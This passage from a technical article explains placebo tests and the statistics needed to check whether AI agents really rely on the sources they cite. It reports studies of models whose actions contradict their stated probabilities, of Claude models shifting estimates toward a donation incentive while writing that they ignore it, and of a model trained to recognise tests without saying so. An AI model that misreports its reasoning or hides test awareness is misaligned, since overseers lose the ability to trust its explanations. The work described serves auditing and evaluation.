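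These tests all require the tester to suspect a particular input. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that can detect missing information without identifying its source. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then ask it in a separate conversation what it would do for the same patient.

Suppose the model's stated probability of disease summarizes everything it has learned about the disease from the patient's record. Then two patients with the same stated probability should have the same chance of each action, and nothing else in their records should help predict which action the model chooses. This holds even if the model weighs the harms of a wrong diagnosis in its own way and chooses somewhat randomly.

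Yamin and colleagues test a consequence of this condition. Once the stated probability is known, the action should reveal nothing more about whether the patient really has the disease:

P(disease | stated probability, action) = P(disease | stated probability)

For example, suppose a model states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The disease rate is 50% in the first group and 17% in the second, so the model's decisions must reflect information about these patients that the 30% figure leaves out.

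The researchers used four medical tasks. Two used real records to diagnose structural heart disease from heart tracings and diabetes from health data. The other two used artificial cases from a specialist's models of fever and crying in children. For each patient, the language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran each case five times.

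All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of the condition. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from that probability alone, then added the model's action and calculated how much the prediction error fell. The table shows the reduction.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
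| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% (not significant) | −0.1% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% (not significant) | 0.0% (not significant) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% (not significant) | about 30% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That conclusion fits three of the tasks better than it fits heart disease diagnosis, where every model's actions added useful information. The figures for diabetes are near zero, but a model that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would also produce such figures.

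A model can fail the test without withholding anything. If its stated probability varies randomly between conversations, or if it rounds 34% to 30%, its actions can contain information that the stated number lacks.

Passing the test proves little by itself, because a model that stated random probabilities and chose at random would also pass. The researchers therefore also require that the choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this second condition, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated it. Even a model that meets both conditions could be misreporting its beliefs in a way the test cannot detect.

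The test also misses influences that are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a randomly assigned badge made a model more likely to diagnose heart disease but did not affect its stated probability. Because the badge is unrelated to which patients are ill, the model's decisions would contain no extra information about the disease. To detect the badge's influence, a tester would have to return to the broader condition and check whether the badge predicts the model's action among patients with the same stated probability.

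## How can a placebo test give the wrong answer?

A placebo test can suggest that an agent depends on an input when something else changed the decision, or it can find no effect when the agent does use the input. The table lists the main causes of each error, except for a lack of data, which can hide an effect in any test.

| Error | Fault | Example with the purchasing agent | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
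| False sign of dependence | The placebo is visibly wrong | The swapped audit report describes a shoe factory, but the supplier makes pumps | Ask a separate model to pick out the placebo |
| False sign of dependence | The placebo has an effect of its own | A notice about the auditors' schedule makes the supplier look disorganized | Use several kinds of placebo and compare each with no report |
| False sign of dependence | The agent recognizes a test | The file looks artificial, so the agent becomes more cautious | Measure how easily a model can tell test files from real ones |
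| False sign of independence | The placebo still carries information | The swapped report comes from another factory with the same owner | Ask a separate model to guess the original findings from the placebo |
| False sign of independence | The same fact is available elsewhere | A colleague's email repeats the findings, or the model learned them in training | Swap all the copies together, and use cases dated after training |
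| False sign of independence | Opposite effects cancel | Approvals rise for some suppliers and fall for others | Predict the direction for each case before the runs |
| False sign of independence | The outcome is too coarse | The agent becomes less confident but still approves | Record probabilities or ratings as well as decisions |

### Placebos that change the decision themselves

An agent may respond to a mismatch between the placebo and the rest of the file. To check for this, the tester can show a separate model the original and placebo versions of each file in random order and ask which one contains the substitute. If the model is right only about half the time, it cannot tell them apart. A higher score suggests that the mismatch is detectable, but it does not prove that the agent detected it, because the agent was not told to look for a substitute. The tester can then check whether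 the placebo changed decisions more often in the files where the separate model identified it. If it did not, the mismatch is unlikely to explain the result.

A placebo that looks like the other inputs can still affect the decision. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five language models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Before choosing, the models read reviews of features that were not on the list, such as packaging. Praise for a wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism of the same product raised it by 17.1. The models seem to have responded mainly to the mention of the product. A placebo report that only names the supplier might therefore make a purchasing agent more likely to approve it.

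Neutral text can have an effect too. In another experiment, models chose between options such as remote and office work. A passage about work that took neither side raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points compared with no passage. Using this passage as the baseline makes opinions in favour of remote work look less influential and opinions in favour of office work look more influential. Zheng and colleagues found a difference of 27.8 points between the two kinds of opinion with either baseline. A tester who can compare a clean report directly with a damning one can also avoid the problem, because no neutral document is needed.

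If a placebo makes an agent perform worse, the real input can beat it without helping. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) guards against this in a test of whether information about past errors helps small models repair computer programs. To count as useful, the information had to produce more repairs than both a retry without it and a placebo with the same layout. The study used one placebo with the content stripped out and another with errors from a different task, since two placebos are unlikely to do the same accidental harm.

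Of 40 difficult tasks, the models produced a program that passed the public tests for 10 with the real information and 12 with the stripped placebo. İşcan does not treat this result as proof that the two are equivalent. The double requirement is also strict for a test of dependence, because an agent may use a report when it has one but decide just as well without it.

Some placebos have large effects. In Tapwal and colleagues' test of automated judges, a badge that carried no information about quality moved four models' verdicts towards the favoured summary by 18 to 49 percentage points.

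### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes placebo runs as tests more often than original runs, the resulting change in behaviour will look like an effect of the content. If it recognizes both equally often, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to ordinary use.

Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested will miss many cases in which it recognizes the test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of the tests when asked afterward whether the interaction had been a test, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of the tests, compared with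 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Donnelly and colleagues then trained a Qwen model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 91% of the model's answers to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 8% of its answers to messages from real users, and at most about 1% of its answers in two tests of agents. Short exam questions may therefore be much easier to recognize as tests than agent tasks are, at least for this model. None of the three families of methods the researchers tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal state.

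Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measure how realistic a test looks by showing a model one transcript from a simulated safety test and one from real use, then asking which is more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulated transcript 10% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two had looked alike. The rate rose to 26% after the researchers had the model criticize each step of the simulation and rewrote the steps accordingly. They regard a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test, and direct comparison as closer to an upper bound.

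Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model recognizes that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one team found that written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models, while another found that they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. A tester can repeat the analysis without the runs that contain such remarks, as *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes. The models mentioned a test in 2.7% of cases when a cue came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a tool, and these cases did not explain the difference between the two conditions. Models could also have recognized the test without saying so, and this could still have contributed to the difference.

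### Placebos that still carry information

A placebo report that keeps some of the original information will change fewer decisions. This often happens by accident. In the invented example with 400 suppliers, three-quarters of the reports were clean, so most suppliers with clean audits received another clean report. Aggarwal's first set of false market indicators also left the real price and trend in place.

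To check for leaks, the tester can give a separate model only the placebo and have it guess the content of the original. If the model guesses better than it would without the placebo, the placebo carries information about the case.

Sometimes no perfect placebo is available. Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, show how to use an imperfect one in studies without random assignment. Simply subtracting the placebo estimate from the main one assumes that the treatment has no effect on the placebo outcome and that both estimates have the same bias. Rohde and Hazlett replace these two assumptions with ranges:

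adjusted effect = observed effect − m × (observed placebo effect − true placebo effect)

The term in brackets is the bias in the placebo estimate, and m is the bias in the main estimate divided by the bias in the placebo estimate. The researcher cannot determine m or the true placebo effect from the data, so they have to argue for a plausible range for each and calculate the main effect at the ends of those ranges.

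Suppose an auditor has only the purchasing agent's logs. The agent approved suppliers with clean audits 30 percentage points more often than suppliers with damning ones. The auditor's placebo outcome is the agent's earlier decisions on the same suppliers, which show a gap of 12 points. Subtracting the two gives an effect of 18 points. But the agent may have seen some preliminary findings before making those earlier decisions, so the audits could have caused up to 4 of the 12 points. The auditor also thinks the bias in the later decisions could be from half to twice the bias in the earlier ones.

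The lowest estimate is 30 − 2 × (12 − 0) = 6 points, and the highest is 30 − 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 26 points. If the audits had no effect on the earlier decisions, m would have to reach 2.5 for the adjusted effect to be zero. Skeptics can argue about whether a bias that large is credible. Sampling error widens the range. When the two outcomes have different scales, Rohde and Hazlett compare the biases as correlations instead.

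They tried the method on a job-training programme that researchers had also studied in a randomized experiment. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the range from the non-experimental data contained the experimental result. This is encouraging, though they knew the experimental result when they chose the example. Penning de Vries and Groenwold also suggest that accepting a range may sometimes be better than relying on strong assumptions to get a single figure.

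A tester who assigns reports at random need not worry about confounding, but can use the same reasoning when the placebo is not inert. Suppose the real report raises approvals by 10 points compared with the placebo, and the placebo could shift approvals by up to 8 points in either direction, about as much as the neutral passage on work did. The real report would then raise approvals by 2 to 18 points compared with an inert document.

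### When another input supplies the same fact

A placebo test can make a report seem unnecessary because the agent can find the same fact elsewhere in its file. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures how often this causes wrong results in tests on long documents, where a fact may appear in a paragraph, a table and a chart. In 41% to 56% of the relevant cases, hiding one copy left the answer unchanged, but hiding every copy changed it.

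The tester can detect this by replacing the inputs both separately and together. The table extends the earlier example of a damning audit report and a colleague's email. It shows three ways the two inputs could affect how often the purchasing agent rejects a supplier.

| How the two inputs work | Both real | Placebo report, real email | Real report, placebo email | Both placebos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
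| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Each adds something | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| The agent needs both | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Replacing the two inputs one at a time gives each a score of 0 points in the top row, 40 in the middle row and 80 in the bottom row. The scores add up to the true joint effect of 80 points only in the middle row.

Some researchers divide the credit using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent does not lower the score, but each has a Shapley value of 14/3, or about 4.7 points. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) uses the same method for failures that occur only when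 two steps both go wrong.

Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they give the report and the email 40 points each in all three rows of the table. A tester who wants to know whether either document alone would have been enough has to look at the four conditions separately. Each extra input doubles the number of conditions, so in a large file it is more practical to search for every document that states the fact and replace them all at once.

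Deleting text at random, as ContextCite does, does not always solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues tested how well several methods could tell answers taken from passages apart from answers taken from memory. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and deleting all the passages at once scored 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. They explain that a deletion removes support for every possible answer at once, while a false value in the passages forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

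### When the model already knows the answer

A model may also have learned the fact in training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure this for share prices. They give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. They add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a score for the model's apparent recall.

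For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A tester who replaced the headline about the loan might find no change in the forecast and conclude that the model doesn't use headlines. That would be right for this case but could be wrong for tomorrow's news, which the model cannot have memorized.

The average score fell to almost zero after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Before that date, the model's forecasts from headlines were more accurate for the companies and days where its answers indicated recall, but this relationship disappeared in 2024. Gao and colleagues' question is easy to ask, so a tester could use it to set aside cases the model may have memorized.

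Using only cases dated after the model's training cutoff is a more thorough remedy. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that models could recall exact values of market indices and economic indicators from before their training cutoff but none from after it. It also reports that the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of several trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. Different market conditions could explain some of that fall.

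A model's knowledge does not always end sharply when its training data does, so *FinCutBench* (2026) uses questions about financial facts from each month to estimate when that knowledge starts to decline and when it runs out. The main disadvantage of recent cases is that few exist for a new model.

### Effects that cancel and outcomes that are too coarse

In another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, eight models made everyday business decisions, such as whether to check an order once more. Accounts of past failures lowered the rate of the less cautious choice by 24.6 percentage points, and accounts of reliable performance raised it by 25.3 points. If a tester had mixed the two in equal numbers and averaged the results, the effects would have nearly cancelled out, leaving a difference of 0.4 points.

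Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, avoid this by reversing the direction of the incentive between runs. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some runs, the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and in others if it was below. The researchers compared the two versions and found that most models shifted their estimates towards the side that led to the donation. Claude models often did this while writing that they were ignoring the offer.

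A yes-or-no outcome can also hide an effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with biographies, swapping the gender shifted the larger model's probabilities but rarely changed its answer. The tester can include more borderline cases or ask for a rating on a fine enough scale. A three-point scale produces so many ties that it may be little better than a yes-or-no answer.

### Runs with many steps

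Restarting each run from a saved state keeps the earlier steps the same, but one swapped input can still change every later search, result and decision.

Shah describes a mistake that this variation can cause. Suppose the agent makes a bad choice at step 6 half the time, whatever happened at step 2, and did so in the recorded run. If a tester changes something at step 2 and runs the agent again, half of the new runs will end well. Step 2 will look like the cause of the failure, even though the improvement came from giving the agent another chance at step 6.

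The remedy is to rerun the original input from the same saved state, as many times as the placebo, and compare the two sets of new runs. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, used this design in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent does household chores. At each of 172 points in 43 recorded games, a program restored the game, made the agent take either its original action or one of four alternatives, and then let it continue playing. Each action at each point had two separate sets of 16 runs, for a total of 27,520 runs.

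A test can overstate the benefit of changing an action if it doesn't also rerun the original action. Zhang examined 30 games that the agent had lost, and returned to the step in each that a language model had rated worst. One set of runs identified the most successful alternative action, and another measured how often it succeeded, so that a lucky choice would not inflate the result. The alternative led to success in 10.4% of runs and the repeated original action in 5.4%, a gain of 5.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.2 to 13.5. Comparing the alternative with the recorded games, all of which had failed, would have put the gain at 10.4 points.

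Most individual effects were too small to measure. Zhang compared the success rate after the original action with the average for the four alternatives, and the difference was distinguishable from zero at only three of the 172 points. In an earlier measurement with three runs per action, 105 of the points had shown no difference at all. With 16 runs, 31 of those 105 showed some difference, though chance could explain all of these differences. Zhang therefore warns against reading a measured zero as "no effect".

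The two sets of runs agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.74) but less well on their order (rank correlation 0.33). This could happen if a few large effects appeared in both sets while the order of the many small ones changed by chance. A tester who ranks an agent's inputs by importance should repeat the measurement before relying on the order. Zhang changed the agent's actions in one game with one small model, so the figures may not apply to tests that swap documents, but the same design can be used for those tests.

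Shah suggests finding the step that settled an outcome by restarting the run at each step and picking the latest one from which the outcome still changes detectably. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step process with a known cause. With too few runs, it could pick an earlier step because the decisive step's effect was not yet detectable.

Replays also don't copy the original run exactly, so Shah's software reports how often an unchanged replay repeats the original action. Testers usually have to simulate tools that send emails or make payments. When no program can rerun the later steps, *CausalFlow* (2026) predicts their results, and a wrong prediction could produce a false effect or hide a real one.

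### Selective reporting

Even a sound test can mislead readers if researchers publish only the results they like. In *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023) examined 377 papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021. If every placebo test were free of bias, about 5% would still be statistically significant by chance, half of them in the same direction as the paper's main result.

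| Significant placebo tests | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as the main result | 2.5% | 1.29% |
| Either direction | 5% | 3.10% |

Both shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. Some of the research designs must also have been biased, which should have pushed the figures above 5%. In at least 98.9% of the papers, researchers concluded that the placebo tests supported their methods. Dreber and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and regard the result as strong evidence of underreporting. The result doesn't show whether researchers left out failed tests, adjusted them until they passed or abandoned the papers. Overestimating statistical error could also produce fewer significant results than expected.

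The temptation may be greater with agents, because a tester can produce dozens of placebo reports in an afternoon. If an agent ignores its audit reports and a tester tries ten independent placebos, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant effect at the 5% level. A developer could publish that one as evidence that the agent uses its sources, and a critic of another agent could publish only the placebo with the smallest effect to suggest that it doesn't. Both should choose the placebos before the runs and report all of them. İşcan went further by keeping a withdrawn result on record, a gain of 6 percentage points that disappeared once every method had the same number of attempts.

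### When independence is not a fault

Even when a placebo test correctly finds that a decision did not depend on a cited source, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent rejects a supplier for repeated late deliveries and adds that the audit "also raises concerns". The delivery records were enough to justify the rejection, and the agent never suggested that the audit was needed. It cited the audit to give the manager a second reason and something to check. Replacing the audit should not change the decision, and an agent that approved the supplier without it would be ignoring the delivery records.

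An input can also be a safeguard that matters only when it contains bad news. Suppose the agent approves a supplier 90% of the time when it sees a clean audit report, 90% when a notice about the auditors' schedule replaces the report, and 10% when the report is damning. The placebo test shows no content effect for the clean report, even though a damning report could have reversed the decision. If the agent writes that it approved the supplier because the audit found no serious defects, a counterfactual edit tests that statement better than a placebo does. The manager may still worry that the agent treats a document with no audit findings as a clean report.

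The tester therefore has to decide what role the agent is claiming for each source before choosing a test. One way is to have the agent label each source, during the original run, as necessary for the decision or as additional support. If replacing a "necessary" source with a sound placebo changes nothing, the label was wrong. For a source labelled as support, the tester can replace the main evidence as well and see whether the supporting source then makes a difference. If it still makes none, the citation may help a reader verify the claim, but the agent probably gave the source little weight.

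## How many cases and runs does a placebo test need?

A placebo test with too few cases or runs can miss a real effect. In economics, this can make a study look more reliable than it is, because finding no placebo effect counts in the study's favor. When the test is of an agent, a tester who reads "no significant difference" as "the agent did not use the report" can wrongly conclude that the agent ignored a report it used.

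Suppose a favourable audit report makes the purchasing agent approve 5 percentage points more suppliers than a placebo report does. The tester runs the agent on 50 suppliers, once with each report, and its decision differs for about 15% of them. The tester would find a significant difference in only about 15% of such tests. In the other 85%, they might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the audits.

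### Counting the pairs that disagree

The agent's two decisions on the same supplier form a pair. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no decisions, uses only the pairs that disagree, because a supplier that the agent approves (or rejects) both times gives no information about which report leads to more approvals. The tester needs roughly this many pairs:

pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs that disagree / (net shift)²

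The net shift is the share of suppliers approved only with the real report minus the share approved only with the placebo. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

If 15% of pairs disagree and the net shift is 5 points, the tester needs 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 pairs. About 70 of those pairs would disagree, 47 in one direction and 23 in the other.

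With approval rates near 50%, a tester who used different suppliers for the two reports would need about 3,140 runs instead of 940. The formula becomes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 suppliers for each report. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired testing on 40 pairs of models that had answered the same questions, and found that the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions.

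Pairing reduces the number of runs needed because some suppliers are easy to approve and others easy to reject. If the agent instead had a 70% chance of approving every supplier, regardless of what it read, 42% of pairs would disagree by chance. The tester would then need about 1,320 pairs, and pairing would not reduce the number of runs.

Kotawala also describes an easy way to end up with half the pairs a test needs. A tester might take the sample size for an unpaired test from a calculator and reduce it to allow for pairing, but some calculators use a formula that leaves out the variation in one of the two groups. In one example the correct number was 1,028 pairs, and three of the five tools and formulas led to 515. Kotawala does not know how often this happens in published studies.

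The same formula gives the smallest effect that a test of a given size would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable effect = 2.80 × √(share of pairs that disagree / pairs)

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used paired tests to look for unmentioned influences on models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They calculate that if 20% of pairs disagree, 400 pairs can detect a shift of 6.3 points and 1,600 pairs a shift of 3.1 points. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many pairs. A test will detect an effect 70% as large as its smallest detectable effect only about half the time.

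The share of pairs whose outcomes differ matters as much as the number of pairs. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, adding evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was correct in only 2.5% to 7.5% of cases. A 3.0-point gain from adding evidence was therefore better supported than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, which changed more answers both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

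Researchers should also account for the pairing when they calculate confidence intervals. Arcuschin and colleagues reported 52 influences that had passed a strict paired test, but they calculated the 95% intervals with a method for independent groups, and 17 of them included zero. In one case where the interval excluded zero, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to an ethnic minority. The reported interval of 2.7 to 9.3 points corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0004, while the paired test gave a p-value below one in a trillion.

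### Testing whether a difference is small

Only an equivalence test can support the conclusion that an agent did not depend on a report. PoliSciData's *New Statistical Method Challenges Causal Inference Standards in Political Science* summarizes Hartman and Hidalgo's argument that researchers should start by assuming a difference and require strong evidence against it. In a test of an agent, this puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the agent ignored the report.

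The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one test is whether the data rule out an effect of +5 points or more, and the other is whether they rule out an effect of −5 points or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.

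If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires:

pairs = 8.56 × share of pairs that disagree / (margin)²

With 15% disagreement, a 5-point margin and no true difference, the test needs about 515 pairs. If the true difference is 2 points, it needs about 1,030, because the difference is closer to the edge of the margin. With no true difference but a 2-point margin, it needs about 3,200.

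The table shows four invented results, all with 15% disagreement and a margin of 5 points.

| Pairs | Estimated effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 6.0 points | 2.5 to 9.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | The agent depended on the report |
| 470 | 0.5 points | −3.0 to 4.0 | −2.4 to 3.4 | Any average effect is smaller than the margin |
| 470 | 2.5 points | −1.0 to 6.0 | −0.4 to 5.4 | Inconclusive |
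| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 0.8 to 4.2 | 1.1 to 3.9 | The report had an effect, but a small one |

Aggarwal's follow-up experiment with altered market data used 48 new cases and was inconclusive, like the result in the third row. The 90% interval ran from −0.7 to 5.9 points, so the data were consistent with no effect or with an effect larger than the 5-point margin.

The tester should base the margin on the smallest effect that would matter to the people who rely on the agent's explanations. Five points is 50 decisions in every thousand, which may be too many to ignore if each rejected supplier loses a contract.

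### More cases or more runs?

A tester with only 100 suppliers could run the agent ten times with each report on every supplier to get 1,000 pairs of decisions, but those pairs would not be independent. If one supplier's audit contains an unusual finding that the agent always reacts to, the placebo will change the decision on that supplier repeatedly. Repeated runs make the estimate for that supplier more precise but provide no information about the others.

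*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, uses a standard correction for this. With n cases and m pairs of runs for each:

effective pairs = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in the paired differences that lies between cases rather than between runs of the same case. The part in brackets, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, is the design effect. If ρ is 0.3, ten pairs of runs on each of 100 suppliers give as much information as about 270 independent pairs, and more runs on the same suppliers could not raise that number above 333 (100 / 0.3).

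The table shows what a tester gets from 1,000 pairs of runs, again with 15% disagreement.

| Cases | Pairs of runs per case | Effective pairs, ρ = 0.05 | Smallest detectable effect | Effective pairs, ρ = 0.3 | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 833 | 3.8 points | 455 | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 690 | 4.1 points | 270 | 6.6 points |
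| 20 | 50 | 290 | 6.4 points | 64 | 13.6 points |

A fixed total number of runs is therefore best spread over as many cases as possible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, reach the same conclusion for measurements of an agent's accuracy. In their example, the variation between tasks is five times the variation between runs, and four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10.

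Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula for confidence intervals that conflicts with this advice because it treats every run as independent. On the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, they ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 questions and measured an intraclass correlation of 0.561. For conclusions about this kind of question in general, the simpler formula would make the interval about one-sixth as wide as it should be.

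Published values of ρ vary widely. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several documents. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, values ranged from almost zero to 0.31, and results on all nine measures varied more between runs of the same scenario than between scenarios. When ρ is that low, extra runs are almost as useful as extra cases.

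These figures describe how well agents did, not how much their decisions changed between two versions of an input. A hard question is hard in both conditions, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the variation between cases. The correlation for a placebo test may be much lower than these figures, so testers should estimate it in a small pilot.

Extra runs are the better choice when cases are scarce or expensive. If one case has a fixed cost for writing and checking the placebo, the most economical number of runs is:

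pairs of runs per case = √((cost of preparing a case / cost of one pair of runs) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If ρ is 0.3 and preparing a case costs 25 times as much as a pair of runs, the best number of pairs per case is about eight. If preparing a case costs the same as a pair of runs, it is one or two.

A tester who wants to know whether the agent depended on the report in a particular case has to repeat that case. Detecting a 20-percentage-point change in a probability near 50% takes about 100 runs with each report.

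### Measuring probabilities instead of decisions

An input can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer, as the experiment with biographies showed. A tester who can read the probabilities will see the shift without extra runs.

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation. They started with the probabilities that two Llama models had given for 100 patient cases on three medical questions. They then added random noise to each answer to create an "edited" and a "paraphrased" version, with extra noise in the edited version to represent a true effect. They repeated this 1,000 times for each effect size and noise level.

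Two measures used the probabilities directly. One was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the smaller model's advice on whether to visit a clinic, these two measures detected moderate effects almost every time. The flip rate and two other measures based on final answers detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected by chance. When there was no effect, the false alarm rate averaged 4.3%.

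The gap was largest when nearly all the answers were the same. The smaller model said that 99 of the 100 patients needed tests or other resources. On this question, two of the answer-based measures never detected an effect, whatever its size.

The simulation favoured the probability measures by giving them exact probabilities, while the other measures got only one randomly drawn answer per version. The simulated effect also pushed answers up or down at random, whereas a tester usually predicts a direction. But the probability measures had an advantage in real data too. In a separate set of 1,724 biographies, swapping the person's gender had a clear effect on the smaller Qwen model's probabilities (p = 0.00002), but the difference in flip rates was not significant (p = 0.093).

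The Jensen–Shannon divergence does not record direction, so the average change in log-odds is a better choice when the tester predicts one.

Many commercial models do not give users these probabilities. Yang and colleagues name Claude as an example, and add that the measures are not meaningful for open-ended text. The probabilities can also mislead when an agent reasons before it decides. A model that has written three paragraphs against a supplier will give "reject" a probability close to 100%, even if it would have argued for approval in half of all runs. The tester still needs several runs to see how often each argument appears.

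Testers also cannot always make a model less random. Arcuschin and colleagues note that OpenAI's reasoning models accept only one value of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Testers who cannot see the model's probabilities can estimate them from repeated runs, but this is slow. Ten runs estimate a probability near 50% only to within about 30 percentage points either way.

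### The smallest effects that two published experiments could detect

Readers can calculate the smallest detectable effect of a finished experiment from its confidence interval. They should not calculate its power from the effect that the researchers happened to observe, because that figure only restates the p-value. The width of the interval is the useful part:

smallest detectable effect = 2.80 × width of the 95% interval / 3.92

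In Wang's 18 pairs of trading runs with real and swapped headlines, the 95% interval for the change in total return was 6.4 points wide, so the smallest detectable effect was about 4.6 points. With so few pairs, the slightly larger values from the t distribution should replace 1.96 and 0.84, which raises the smallest detectable effect to about 4.9 points. For the runs without headlines, the formula with 1.96 and 0.84 gives 4.4 points.

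A fund manager would care about much smaller effects, but detecting a 1-point change in return would take about 380 pairs at the same level of noise. The 18 pairs may also contain less information than 18 independent ones, because they come from only six combinations of model and market period.

Most of the noise seems to be ordinary variation between runs. Runs with different seeds differ by 5.2 points on average. If returns are roughly normally distributed, that variation alone would give the average of 18 pairs a standard error of about 1.5 points, close to the 1.6 implied by the interval.

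Khan and Bhuyan report that the smallest effect their citation study could detect with 80% power was about 7 points, so they call their result a "bounded null" rather than an absence of effect. They calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions, because one answer could contain up to seven cited statements.

The two limits, 4.6 points of return and 7 points of citation rate, are in different units, so each has to be compared with the effects that would matter in its own experiment. In the 2026 market period, the best and worst models' average returns were 8.7 points apart, so the trading experiment could detect only effects at least about half as large as that gap. On Natural Questions, 14.0% of the original model's citations moved, so a 7-point drop would have halved the rate.

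A single detection limit also hides differences between datasets. On RAGTruth, only 2.9% of the original model's citations moved, so a 7-point improvement was impossible. The RAGTruth intervals imply a smallest detectable effect of 2 to 3 points before any correction for multiple tests, so an agent would have had to eliminate most of these errors to show a clear improvement.

### Permutation tests

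The formulas above are approximations that work poorly when only a few decisions change. A permutation test avoids these formulas by shuffling the labels "real" and "placebo" and checking how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the original.

With one run per report, the tester shuffles the labels within each pair. Suppose the placebo changes eight decisions, all from approval to rejection. If the labels made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way with probability 2/256, or 0.8%. A split at least as uneven as seven to one would have a probability of 18/256, or 7%, so a seven-to-one result would not be significant.

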